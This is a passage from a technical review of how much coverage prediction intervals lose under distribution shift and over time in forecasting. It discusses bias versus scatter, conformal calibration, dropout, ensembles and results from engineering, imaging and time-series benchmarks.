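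The last row shows that a change can also cause overcoverage. This happens when the errors shrink or the intervals widen more than necessary. In the engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, for example, a Gaussian process covered every test point at ship speeds above the training range. A Gaussian process is a non-neural method whose intervals widen with distance from the training data. In this case they were twice as wide as the whole range of the target, which is too wide to be useful.

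Bias and excess scatter can cause the same loss of coverage, so a coverage figure alone isn't enough to tell them apart. *Voxel-wise Bayesian Estimation for Multi-Population Positronium Lifetime Imaging* (2026), a medical imaging paper, reports that intervals of two standard deviations covered 69% of true values instead of the expected 95%. Either a bias of 1.5 standard deviations or errors with twice the stated scatter would explain this. The suggested check is to compute the average error, which requires true outcomes. Counting the misses above and below the interval would serve the same purpose.

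Growth in the typical size of the errors tends to accompany lost coverage, but it doesn't identify the cause. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in root-mean-square error and the loss of coverage. In the formula, the root-mean-square error is σ√(b² + k²). If it grows by a factor of 1.41, coverage falls to about 75% whether bias or scatter is responsible. If it grows by a factor of 2.24, coverage falls to 54% when scatter alone is responsible, but to 36% when the cause is a bias of 2σ with unchanged scatter.

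The size of the drop also depends on coverage before the change. The spread-only ensemble from the earlier sensor example had an interval of 30 ± 2.3 for outcomes with a standard deviation of 5, so k was about 3.5 and coverage was 36% before any change. If the true concentrations then rise by 5 while the predictions stay the same, its coverage drops by 13 points to 22%. Coverage of the full interval, 30 ± 8.2, drops by 16 points to 74%. Judged by the drop alone, the spread-only ensemble would look more robust, but its drop is smaller only because its coverage was already low.

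### Recentring and widening

Suppose the engineers find that winter concentrations average 5 above the predictions. With σ = 5, this is the case b = 1. They can add 5 to every prediction, which moves the interval from [21.8, 38.2] to [26.8, 43.2] and restores 90% coverage without widening it. If they leave the centre at 30, they need a half-width of about 2.28σ, or 11.4, for the same coverage, which makes the interval 39% wider. The extra width below the prediction adds little coverage, since almost no outcomes fall there.

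In units of σ, the biased interval has a mean Winkler score of 6.4. Widening the interval lowers the score to 5.5, and recentring lowers it to 4.1, the score from before the change. When the change adds noise, no correction can restore the original score. At k = 1.5, the half-width has to grow by half, to 2.47σ, and the best possible score rises in proportion.

Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines*, proved a general version of this for conformal intervals. A constant bias lengthens symmetric intervals by up to twice its size, but leaves the length unchanged if calibration sets the two ends separately. They tested both methods on organ measurements from CT scans reconstructed with few X-ray images. The estimates of right-lung volume were off by 87 cm³ on average. Symmetric intervals averaged 304 cm³ in length and separately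 calibrated ones 200 cm³, and both covered at least 90%. Separate calibration can lengthen intervals when there is little bias to remove, probably because it makes each end depend on a handful of extreme errors. For heart volume, where the bias was under 2 cm³, the separately calibrated intervals were 450 cm³ long and the symmetric ones 303 cm³.

Modest widening also restores less coverage when an interval is centred in the wrong place. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) examined traffic-speed forecasts during transitions between traffic regimes. A method that adjusts interval width as outcomes arrive raised coverage during these transitions by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, which the paper attributes to wrongly centred intervals. The gain may also have been small because the method adjusted to all hours together, since a version with a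 separate adjustment for transitions gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on one of the datasets.

Intervals can cover far more outcomes when the forecasting model accounts for the change. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) compared 80% prediction intervals during a structural break, a lasting change in how a series behaves. A model that ignored the break covered 54% of outcomes, and one with a term for the break's direction covered 80%. The comparison used only 28 forecasts, and the models were refitted for each one on the data up to that month, so they were not limited to data from before the break.

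### What each kind of shift does to the errors

When inputs move outside the training range, the network's curve can diverge from the true curve even though the true relation between inputs and outputs hasn't changed. The gap is a bias at each input. Gaps with the same sign produce a bias over the whole test set, while gaps that are positive for some inputs and negative for others act more like extra scatter.

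Lawal and colleagues report a case in which undercoverage came almost entirely from bias. They trained models to predict the heating load of buildings with glazing of at most 25%, then tested them at 40%. Two of their tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The 95% intervals of the tree-based methods covered 2% to 4% of buildings. If the scatter was unchanged and normally distributed, coverage this low implies a bias of nearly 4σ. Unlike trees, neural networks can continue a trend beyond the training data, so they need not fail in this way. They often still don't widen their intervals enough, which is a separate problem.

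If the relation between inputs and outcome changes, the outcomes shift but the model's predictions for the same inputs do not. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose traffic permanently triples after it appears in a viral video. A model calibrated on the previous eleven months then predicts far too few visitors every day. The wood smoke in the sensor example is the same kind of change.

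A changed relation can also add noise while leaving the centre correct. Stocker and colleagues describe stock returns passing from a calm period into a panic, when the average forecast can remain unbiased while the fixed interval width becomes too small. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026) simulated an increase in measurement noise, after which 90% intervals based on a normal distribution covered 75% of observations, corresponding to k of about 1.4 in the formula. The model's centre may still be the best available. A survey, *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), notes that forecasts can get worse simply because the random shocks have become larger, which is not in itself a reason to abandon the model.

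Overall coverage can fall even if the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. In the earlier example, the intervals cover 95% of dry hours and 70% of humid ones. If winter raises the share of humid hours from 20% to 60%, overall coverage drops from 90% to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%. This is a covariate shift that makes hard cases more common. A winter with only dry hours would instead raise coverage to 95%.

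Finally, interval widths depend on the inputs, so the intervals can narrow even as errors grow. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) predicted student intake at Vietnamese universities, using intervals whose width depended on how closely each programme had filled its quota the year before. Unusually many programmes filled their quotas exactly in 2024, so the average width fell from 65.6 to 51.2 students for 2025. Then a reform changed the admission rules, and the mean absolute error rose from 11.3 to 18.5. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 89% to 75%. The formula would give about 56% if all errors had grown in the same proportion, so a minority of very large errors probably accounts for much of the rise in mean error.

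Real shifts often combine several of these effects. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for separating them. The method compares the old and new data on inputs that are common in both, and splits the increase in a model's average loss into three parts. It works for any loss, including one that counts each miss as 1 and each hit as 0.

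For example, suppose that 10% of summer outcomes fall outside their intervals: 5% in dry hours and 30% in humid ones. From October to January, 60% of hours are humid and mild, with 35% misses, and 40% are freezing, with 60% misses. The overall miss rate is then 45%. Only humid, mild hours occur in both periods, so they form the shared set. The increase of 35 points splits as follows:

- 20 points (from 10% to 30%) come from the greater share of humid hours, which were already hard in summer.
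- 5 points (from 30% to 35%) come from a changed relation within those hours.
- 10 points (from 35% to 45%) come from freezing hours, which the training data didn't contain.

Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the two input-related parts is somewhat arbitrary, but the split helps in choosing a remedy. Reweighting the summer data could address the first part, while addressing the other two would probably require new measurements. The calculation also requires some true outcomes from the new period.

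### Two winters with the same inputs

The engineers generally need true outcomes to notice that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. For example, two possible winters could follow the same summer training data and have identical readings of signal, temperature and humidity. In the first winter, the particles are like summer's, and the true concentrations at one input have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. In the second, the air is full of wood smoke, and the concentrations at that input have a mean of 45 and the same standard deviation.

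A method that uses only the summer data and the winter inputs has the same information in both winters, so it outputs the same interval. A method that involves random draws, such as MC dropout, outputs each possible interval with the same probability in both winters. The shortest 90% interval for the first winter is [21.8, 38.2]. In the second winter, this interval has a bias of 3σ and covers 9% of outcomes. The shortest single interval with at least 90% coverage in both winters is about [23.6, 51.4], which is 69% wider than either winter requires. The second mean also need not be 45, and for any finite interval there is a possible winter in which nearly all outcomes lie outside it.

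No method can therefore give intervals that are both narrow and valid regardless of how the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. This limit applies to quantile regression, dropout, ensembles and conformal calibration on summer data. More winter inputs don't help, because the inputs are the same in both winters. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a version for classification, with a coverage target for every class, in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Even with unlimited inputs from the new distribution, a rule that is valid in both of the cases they consider must output larger sets of labels than necessary in one of them.

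One also cannot estimate the lost coverage from inputs alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift completely determine the new relation between inputs and labels. The same reasoning applies to coverage, with "the interval contains the outcome" in place of "the label is correct".

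An alarm based on the model's own uncertainty also misses changes that affect only the labels. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, averaged predicted error scores over 10,000 images to detect when a classifier had become unreliable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed. The design guaranteed the second result, because identical images get identical scores, so that result illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

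When the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes in practice, the inputs often change too, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such mixed changes are detectable. But the change in the inputs can be small. Lawal and colleagues include data from a real air-quality sensor in its first winter, when the season and the sensor's ageing changed the relation between its signal and carbon monoxide. For any one input, at most 1.6% of the winter values fell outside the range of the earlier data.

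### What can tell the two winters apart

The engineers can rule out one of the winters in advance by assuming a pure covariate shift. They can then give more weight to summer hours that resemble winter ones, but this only works for conditions that occurred in summer. The guarantee is also weaker when they have to estimate the weights. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that useful prediction sets can't then have an exact finite-sample guarantee, and aims for approximate validity in large samples.

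Another possible assumption is target shift, in which the distribution of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) constructs prediction sets for this case. Target shift is a natural assumption for a sensor because the particles cause the signal. If high concentrations are more common in winter, a given signal will on average correspond to a higher concentration than in summer, even though the sensor has not changed. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same data imply different error rates under covariate shift and target shift, so the choice between the assumptions has to come from knowledge of the sensor.

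A weaker assumption allows the relation between inputs and outcome to change by a limited amount. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reweight the data for the change in inputs, then raise the calibration level to allow for the worst permitted change in the relation. If at most 5% of the outcome probability at each input can move to other values, a 90% guarantee requires calibration at the 95% level. If 10% can move, the required level is 100% and the interval becomes infinite. Users can't determine the right allowance from the inputs, so they have to choose it.

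Observing new outcomes reduces the need for such assumptions. If the two winters above were the only possibilities, a single reference reading at that input would have a 93% probability of falling on the correct side of 37.5, the midpoint between the two means.

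## How much coverage is lost when the inputs or the population change?

Engineers can't measure how much coverage a model's intervals have lost in new conditions until they collect outcomes there. Researchers can run a similar test on existing data by setting aside a part that differs from the rest, building the intervals without it, and counting how many of its outcomes fall inside. In such tests the loss has ranged from one or two percentage points to almost all of the coverage, and it depended more on the dataset than on the method.

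### Seven engineering datasets, three grades of shift

Lawal and colleagues chose a shift variable for each of seven public engineering datasets. This is a quantity, such as concrete age or ship speed, that might well fall outside the range of the training data when engineers use the model.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training data | Test data under hard shift | Growth of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
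| Concrete | strength | up to 28 days old | older than 28 days | 3.6-fold |
| Energy | heating load of a building | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold |
| Power plant | electrical output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% of hours | 1.4-fold |
| Yacht | resistance of the hull | lower speeds | higher speeds | 70-fold |
| Naval | wear of a gas turbine's compressor | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
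| Turbofan | remaining life of a jet engine | engines with compressor faults | engines with compressor and fan faults | 1.4-fold |
| Air sensor | carbon monoxide | before 1 December 2004 | from 1 December 2004 | 2-fold |

The last column compares the root-mean-square error under hard shift with the error on a random split, and gives the median over 11 methods.

The benchmark has three grades of shift. In the random split, the test data come from the same range as the training data. In the soft shift, each row goes into the training pool with a probability that falls as the shift variable rises. That probability is 82% for a row one standard deviation below the average and 18% for a row one standard deviation above it. Both sets then span the whole range, but most of the test rows have high values. The turbofan data have no such variable, so their soft shift puts all the engines of the first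 kind and a random fifth of the second into the training pool. The third grade, the hard shift, is the one in the table.

All intervals have a nominal level of 95%. The dropout and ensemble intervals include a predicted noise variance, so a missing noise term can't explain their loss of coverage. These two methods and quantile regression all use networks with two hidden layers, while the conformal methods relevant here, split conformal prediction and CQR, are built on decision trees. Lawal and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds and tuned each method without using the shifted data.

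The next table gives their results as percentages, averaged over the seven datasets. Width is the mean interval width as a percentage of the target's range.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 90 | 85 | 77 | 46 | 27 |
| MC dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 | 31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 | 41 |
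| Split conformal (trees) | 96 | 89 | 79 | 48 | 22 |
| CQR (trees) | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 | 31 |

On the random split, dropout and the deep ensemble reach the nominal level without calibration, unlike the spread-only versions that Kompa and colleagues tested. Neither falls below 92% coverage on any dataset. Only the quantile network clearly undercovers before the shift, by 5 points.

Coverage falls by 3 to 7 points under the soft shift. After correcting for multiple testing, Lawal and colleagues found this loss statistically significant for split conformal prediction and CQR, but not for the three neural methods.

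Coverage drops further in some parts of the data than it does on average. Each test set was divided into three to five groups, by concrete age or air humidity for example. The deep ensemble covered 91% overall and 81% in the group with the lowest coverage. On three of the datasets the groups are bands of the shift variable, so low coverage in a group can mean low coverage far from the training data. Some of the gap is due to chance, because the lowest of several noisy figures is below their average even when true coverage is the same in every group. With four groups of 100 points each and a true coverage of 91%, the lowest would average about 88%.

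Under hard shift, the methods in the table lose 31 to 48 percentage points of coverage. Dropout keeps the most coverage, and its intervals are narrower than the deep ensemble's. The ensemble covers less because its predictions were worse. Its average error was 36% of the target's range, compared with 23% for dropout and 39% for the quantile network. This is weak evidence in favour of dropout. A test on the Winkler scores of 11 methods found no consistent ranking under hard shift (p = 0.63), though with only seven datasets it could have missed a real difference.

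### Why some shifts cost more than others

Five of the hard shifts are extrapolations, in which every test input lies outside the training range. Coverage on these averaged 46% across 11 methods. In the other two, the turbofan and air-sensor data, the test inputs largely overlap with the training inputs but the relation between inputs and outcome changes, and coverage averaged 81%.

In the earlier example of two winters with the same inputs, a conditional shift reduced coverage to 9%. The two conditional shifts in this benchmark happened to be small, as the growth of the errors shows, so they are not evidence that conditional shifts are milder in general.

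Error growth alone could explain the difference in coverage between the five extrapolations and the two conditional shifts. Suppose 95% intervals keep their width while unbiased, normally distributed errors grow by the factors in the first table. The formula from the previous section then gives coverage of 84% for 1.4-fold growth, 67% for 2-fold, 41% for 3.6-fold and 2% for 70-fold. The average is 33% for the extrapolations and 76% for the conditional shifts. The measured averages are both higher, probably because many intervals did widen somewhat, but the gap between them is about as large as the calculated one. This fits the rank correlation of 0.74 from the previous section.

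A method's accuracy after the shift is a poor guide to its coverage. Split conformal prediction had the smallest errors of all the methods under hard shift, 18% of the target's range, but its intervals covered only 48% of outcomes because their width is constant.

The low averages of the two conformal methods are also due in large part to their underlying tree models. The trees' predictions stay constant beyond the training range, which ruined coverage on the energy data and on the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed and both methods had zero coverage. The averages in the table imply that coverage on the remaining five datasets averaged about 67% for split conformal prediction and 78% for CQR. On the energy data, the deep ensemble's average prediction of 24.5 kWh/m² was much closer to the true 25.4 than the trees' was, but a network won't necessarily continue a trend in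 the right direction.

### A real sensor's first winter

The air-sensor data closely resemble the invented city's problem. A device with five gas-sensing channels stood next to a certified analyser on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. Lawal and colleagues trained on the hours before December and then calculated monthly coverage for one of their five seeds.

The four methods in this check covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December. From December to March, monthly coverage was 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble, 86% to 93% for CQR, and 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process.

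Coverage dropped in the first month and then stayed roughly level. The sensor was both ageing and entering its first winter, but if ageing were the main cause, coverage should have kept falling. The change of season fits the pattern better. It also means the engineers could have checked their intervals every month until November without seeing a problem. This was the mildest of the seven hard shifts, with coverage between 71% and 92% for the 11 methods.

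### Tuning and splitting the old data

Testing several settings before the shift might help in choosing a more robust model. Lawal and colleagues tried up to 12 settings per method, such as different dropout rates and network sizes, and picked the one with the best Winkler score on held-out training data. They compared it with the default setting on each test set.

On the random split and under soft shift, larger validation gains from tuning tended to come with larger test gains, with rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40. Under hard shift the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned model beat the default in 49% of cases. Data from inside the training range can't show which setting will extrapolate well. Tuning also made little difference to coverage under hard shift. Average coverage ranged from 37% to 73% over the 11 methods with default settings, and from 40% to 75% after tuning.

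A second experiment shows that a change of population is easy to overlook. Each engine in the turbofan data contributes many rows, one per operating cycle. The benchmark normally calibrates conformal intervals on whole engines that the model hasn't trained on. When Lawal and colleagues instead drew calibration rows at random, most came from engines that also supplied training rows. The model's errors on these rows were too small, so the intervals came out 10% to 30% narrower. On new engines with the same type of fault, coverage fell from 96% to 90% for split conformal prediction and from 95% to 93% for CQR. In the worst band of remaining life, split conformal coverage fell from 90% to 78%. An ordinary random split of the rows would have hidden this loss, because it also puts the same engines in the test set.

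The city has the same problem if it trains a model on one sensor and then installs fifty others, because those sensors are a new population even in summer.

### Calibrated intervals on shifted images

In an earlier benchmark, Gustafsson and colleagues tested networks that estimate a number from a small image, such as the number of cells under a microscope. They used the additive step from CQR to calibrate every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation images. The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so the losses below remain after calibration on data from before the change.

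The benchmark contains 12 datasets and ten methods, which do not include MC dropout. Five of the methods give an interval for every image, and the table shows all of these except a single network with a variance output. The other five can return no prediction for some images. Coverage is in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Change from training to test | Split conformal | Quantile (CQR) | Ensemble, spread only | Deep ensemble with variances |
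|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | none | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells-Tails | counts beyond both ends of the range | 55 | 52 | 50 | 59 |
| Cells-Gap | counts from a gap in the range | 64 | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| ChairAngle | none | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | angles beyond both ends | 62 | 66 | 61 | 62 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | angles from a gap | 66 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Wealth from satellite images | other African countries | 87 | 82 | 87 | 87 |
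| Heart volume | relaxed instead of contracted hearts | 60 | 71 | 71 | 80 |
| Brain tumour size | other patients | 89 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| Skin lesion size | Austria to Australia | 71 | 72 | 74 | 82 |
| Cell nuclei in tissue | other hospitals and staining | 84 | 68 | 81 | 55 |
| Building area | two US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 76 | 77 | 81 |

Without a shift, all methods' intervals contain about 90% of the true values. On the four synthetic datasets with a shift, they contain between 50% and 75%, and on the six real ones between 55% and 89%. Gustafsson and colleagues found similar patterns for 80% and 95% intervals.

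In the synthetic Cells-Tails dataset, the training images contain 51 to 150 cells and the test images contain 1 to 200. If all counts are equally common, half of the test images lie within the training range. If the intervals still cover 90% of that half, those images contribute 45 percentage points to overall coverage. The deep ensemble with variances covers 59% of all test images, so it would cover about 27% of those outside the training range. The spread-only ensemble covers 50% overall, so it would cover about 10% of them.

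The same calculation for ChairAngle-Tails, where two thirds of the angles lie in the training range, gives 4% to 18% coverage for the remaining third. Coverage is higher in the gaps, at about 38% to 51% for cells and 18% to 45% for chairs, so the intervals seem to be more reliable between two stretches of training data than beyond the ends of the training range.

To test the effect of larger shifts, Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in the test set in four steps, from the training range to the full range. If all counts are again assumed to be equally common, the share of test images within the training range drops from 100% to 79%, 66%, 57% and finally 50%. Coverage also fell for all five methods. Part of this decline comes from the growing share of unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show how quickly coverage falls with distance from the training data. Coverage also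 fell step by step in a similar experiment with chairs, in which the test angles filled more and more of the gap.

No method has the highest coverage on all six real datasets. The deep ensemble with variances has the highest coverage on three of them, but by far the lowest on the tissue images, where plain split conformal prediction does best. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this reversal. Averaged over the six datasets, the coverage of the four methods in the table is between 76% and 80%. The spread-only ensemble does as well as the version with variances, presumably because the calibration step adds a constant width that makes up for the noise the spread leaves out.

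The two mildest losses occur where one would expect them. The brain scans were split randomly by patient, so the test set has new patients from the same population. Its intervals are based on roughly a hundred scans, each cut into many similar slices, which alone could explain a deviation of a few points from 90%. Intuition about the size of a shift isn't always right, though. For the building images, Gustafsson and colleagues replaced rural Austria with Vienna and with a county in Washington state, both of which might seem closer to the training cities, but coverage showed no clear trend.

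They also compared coverage with the growth in prediction error from validation to test images. As in the engineering data, coverage was generally worse where errors had grown more. The tissue images were the one clear exception.

### Letting the model decline

A model that undercovers on unfamiliar inputs could still be useful if it gave no interval for them. In one such method, Gustafsson and colleagues fit a probability density to the internal features that the network computes for the training images. The model gives an interval for a new image only if the density at its features is above a threshold, which they set so that 95% of validation images get an interval.

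| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Coverage, answered images | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| Wealth from satellite images | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Brain tumour size | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Skin lesion size | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Building area | 70% | 77% | 65% |

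These figures are for a single network with a variance output. The method nearly restores 90% coverage on the synthetic data by rejecting about as many images as there are outside the training range, but it helps little on the real data.

For heart volume, the model declined 29% of images, so it detected a change, but it did poorly at picking out the images its intervals would miss. The figures in the table imply that the intervals would have covered about 68% of the declined images, compared with 75% of the answered ones. For Cells-Tails, they would have covered only about 14% of the declined images. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model. That might not be enough, because the features might change without making the prediction worse, or the prediction might get worse without the features changing.

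Withholding intervals when the ensemble's members disagree can lower coverage on the remaining inputs. On the heart images, this rule reduced the coverage of the deep ensemble with variances from 80% to 76% and left 31% of the images without an interval. Disagreement widens the intervals, so the rule probably removed images that the ensemble already covered well.

Of the 12 engineering methods, only a weighted version of conformalized quantile regression (CQR) can leave a test point without an interval, and it did so for 85% of test points under hard shift.

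### Evidence from other benchmarks

The first large comparison of this kind, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), tested dropout, ensembles and other methods for classifying corrupted images, unfamiliar text and altered advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. Ensembles of ten networks held up best in most tests. Calibration on unshifted validation data helped under small shifts, but on the advertising data it gave worse results than no calibration. These results concern class probabilities, so they don't show how many percentage points of coverage a prediction interval would lose.

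Some very low coverage figures in newer regression benchmarks have little to do with the shift. Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, predicted how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins and tested on molecules whose core structures (scaffolds) did not occur in the training data. Nominal 90% intervals from MC dropout covered only 16% of outcomes.

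Badkul and Xie attribute dropout's high confidence partly to unfamiliar inputs, but their other results suggest a different cause. They also built a network with four expert subnetworks and tested two kinds of uncalibrated intervals. Intervals based on disagreement between the experts covered 48% on new scaffolds and 52% on a random split, while those based on the experts' predicted noise covered 40% and 42%. The new scaffolds therefore account for only 2 to 4 points of the 40 to 50 point shortfall in these intervals. Split conformal prediction, calibrated on old scaffolds, still covered 91% on the new ones, so the prediction errors can't have grown much.

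Most of dropout's 74-point coverage shortfall probably existed before the shift. Its intervals came only from the spread of 50 passes, with no noise term, and were less than a tenth as wide as the split conformal ones. There is no random-split coverage figure for dropout to confirm this.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* by Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025) compared seven methods on eight ways of splitting protein data. These ranged from random splits to training on proteins with one mutation and testing on proteins with more. No method was consistently best. Ensembles were often among the most accurate networks but also among the worst calibrated. The dropout and ensemble intervals used only the spread of the outputs.

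On two of the three groups of proteins, Greenman and colleagues found that errors usually grew substantially with the shift, while calibration got only slightly worse. Some methods were well calibrated on the hardest splits, and others were poorly calibrated even on random ones. Calibration may have worsened only slightly because some intervals widened; for one protein, average width typically increased with the shift. It may also be because spread-only intervals start with low coverage, so their coverage has less room to fall. For dropout, they reported the best-calibrated of five dropout rates, so its results may look somewhat better than they should.

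*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025) covers 1,375 prediction tasks with shifted test data and 12 kinds of network, trained with a combination of dropout and another uncertainty method. Its main results concern prediction error and how well the uncertainty tracks it. These results don't measure coverage, because a model's uncertainty can rank its errors perfectly even when its intervals are ten times too narrow.

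### What the benchmarks agree on, and how their designs limit them

Good coverage on a random split is no evidence that coverage will stay good after a shift. In the image benchmark, five methods that all covered about 90% of unshifted cell images covered only 50% to 59% on Cells-Tails. The two large benchmarks also both show that calibration on old data doesn't prevent this drop, and that coverage losses tend to grow with the prediction errors. They don't support a firm ranking of the three neural methods, because dropout has the best average in one benchmark but is absent from the other, and the differences between methods are smaller than those between datasets.

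None of these averages predicts how much coverage a new application will lose, because researchers choose how much of the test set is unfamiliar. If only a tenth of the Cells-Tails test images lay outside the training range, and coverage inside and outside it stayed at the estimated 90% and 27%, the deep ensemble with variances would cover 84% of images instead of 59%. The engineering benchmark uses one threshold per dataset and one steepness for the soft shift, so it doesn't measure how coverage declines between the two grades of shift. Three of its seven datasets come from simulators and one from tests in a towing tank.

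Neither benchmark isolates the effect of calibration on a neural network. The image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues reports only calibrated intervals, and the engineering benchmark compares uncalibrated networks with calibrated trees. The image benchmark also gives interval widths for the validation images but not for the shifted test images, so readers can't tell whether the intervals failed to widen or widened too little.

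The evidence on MC dropout with a noise term comes from a single benchmark that used small networks and at most 3,000 training rows per dataset. Apart from the air sensor test, all of these tests compare one fixed distribution before the change with one fixed distribution after it, so they don't measure coverage when the data keep changing and the model may be refitted.

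## How much coverage is lost as time passes in forecasting?

A forecasting model learns from one period and predicts a later one, so its training and test data rarely have exactly the same distribution. In the largest comparison below, raw 90% intervals from quantile networks covered between 76% and 90% of later outcomes, a smaller loss than in most of the previous section's extrapolation tests. But these figures average over many series and a long test period, and coverage for a single series or season can be far lower. For dropout and ensembles, coverage again depends heavily on whether the interval includes noise.

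### Why errors grow after the training period

Suppose the city's engineers also want to forecast particle concentrations a few days ahead from past readings. To test the network realistically, they need to split the data by time, training on the oldest data, tuning or calibrating on the next stretch, and testing on the most recent. Schweizer and colleagues, for example, use the first 70% of each series for training, the next 20% for calibration and the last 10% for testing. A random split would scatter the test hours among the training hours, so the network would already have trained on the weather and traffic of the same week.

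Errors are usually larger in the test period than in the training period. Part of the gap comes from overfitting, which would appear even if nothing in the city changed. The rest comes from changes over time and the difficulty of forecasting far ahead.

A trend moves outcomes steadily away from the level the network learned. If this adds a bias of 0.1σ per month, the coverage formula from earlier implies that a 90% interval covers 86% of outcomes after five months, 74% after ten and 36% after twenty. The loss is small at first and then accelerates, so a check in the first few months can easily miss it. Most forecasting networks take recent values as inputs, which helps because the inputs move with the outcomes, but the network still has to respond correctly to levels absent from its training data.

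Seasonal changes cause problems when the training or calibration data cover too little of the year. Regime changes, such as the European energy crisis, are more abrupt. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tested price models across that crisis, from September 2021 to mid-January 2023, and found that their forecasts became less accurate during it.

Forecast errors also grow with the horizon, the number of steps ahead, even if the distribution never changes. If a series has hourly changes that are independent and normal with a constant spread, the standard deviation of the error at step h is √h times that at the first step, so it is almost ten times as large at step 96. An interval with the same width at all 96 steps, set to cover 90% of outcomes on average, would cover nearly all outcomes at the first steps but only about 76% at the last.

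In early work on recurrent networks, Stankeviciute, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) calibrated each forecast step separately, but their method assumes exchangeable data. Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, compared this method with newer conformal methods on epidemic, electricity, weather and server data. In their tests, the gap between stated and actual coverage still tended to grow with the forecast horizon.

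### Twelve datasets and three forecasters

*Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (Huang and Qiu, 2025) measured raw and calibrated intervals on 12 public datasets, using three recent deep forecasters, iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS. Each forecaster takes the last 96 time steps as input and predicts the next 96, which is eight hours for five-minute data and four days for hourly data. Each dataset contains multiple series, such as 7 measurements on an electricity transformer or the readings of 862 road sensors.

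For MC dropout, they ran each forecaster 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.3 and took the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outputs. These intervals measure only the spread of the outputs, with no noise term. For quantile regression, they added two output layers for the 5% and 95% quantiles and trained with the pinball loss. Both methods' intervals have a nominal level of 90%. The table gives coverage in per cent, averaged over the three forecasters. The last two columns show the series and the forecast step with the lowest coverage.

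| Dataset | MC dropout | Quantile | Quantile, lowest series | Quantile, lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 24 | 77 | 63 | 72 |
| Electricity use | 32 | 87 | 73 | 86 |
| Solar power | 50 | 89 | 86 | 75 |
| Road occupancy | 53 | 88 | 67 | 86 |
| Transformers, hourly (ETTh1) | 26 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Transformers, hourly (ETTh2) | 23 | 86 | 81 | 84 |
| Transformers, 15 minutes (ETTm1) | 32 | 81 | 75 | 78 |
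| Transformers, 15 minutes (ETTm2) | 28 | 84 | 79 | 82 |
| California traffic (PEMS03) | 32 | 79 | 55 | 74 |
| California traffic (PEMS04) | 34 | 86 | 54 | 84 |
| California traffic (PEMS07) | 42 | 86 | 34 | 85 |
| California traffic (PEMS08) | 37 | 83 | 47 | 80 |

The dropout intervals average 34% coverage, with individual forecasters ranging from 19% to 60%. Across forecasters, coverage ranges from 0.4% to 54% in the lowest series and from 13% to 57% at the lowest step. On average, the dropout intervals are a quarter as wide as the quantile intervals. If the errors were normal, narrowing the quantile intervals by that much would reduce their coverage from 84% to about 27%, so the dropout intervals' narrowness can explain their low coverage without any drift. Kompa and colleagues also found low coverage for such intervals on data that hadn't shifted. Huang and Qiu cite earlier time-series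 experiments by Xu and Xie (2021) and Lin and colleagues (2022) in which dropout coverage was also very low.

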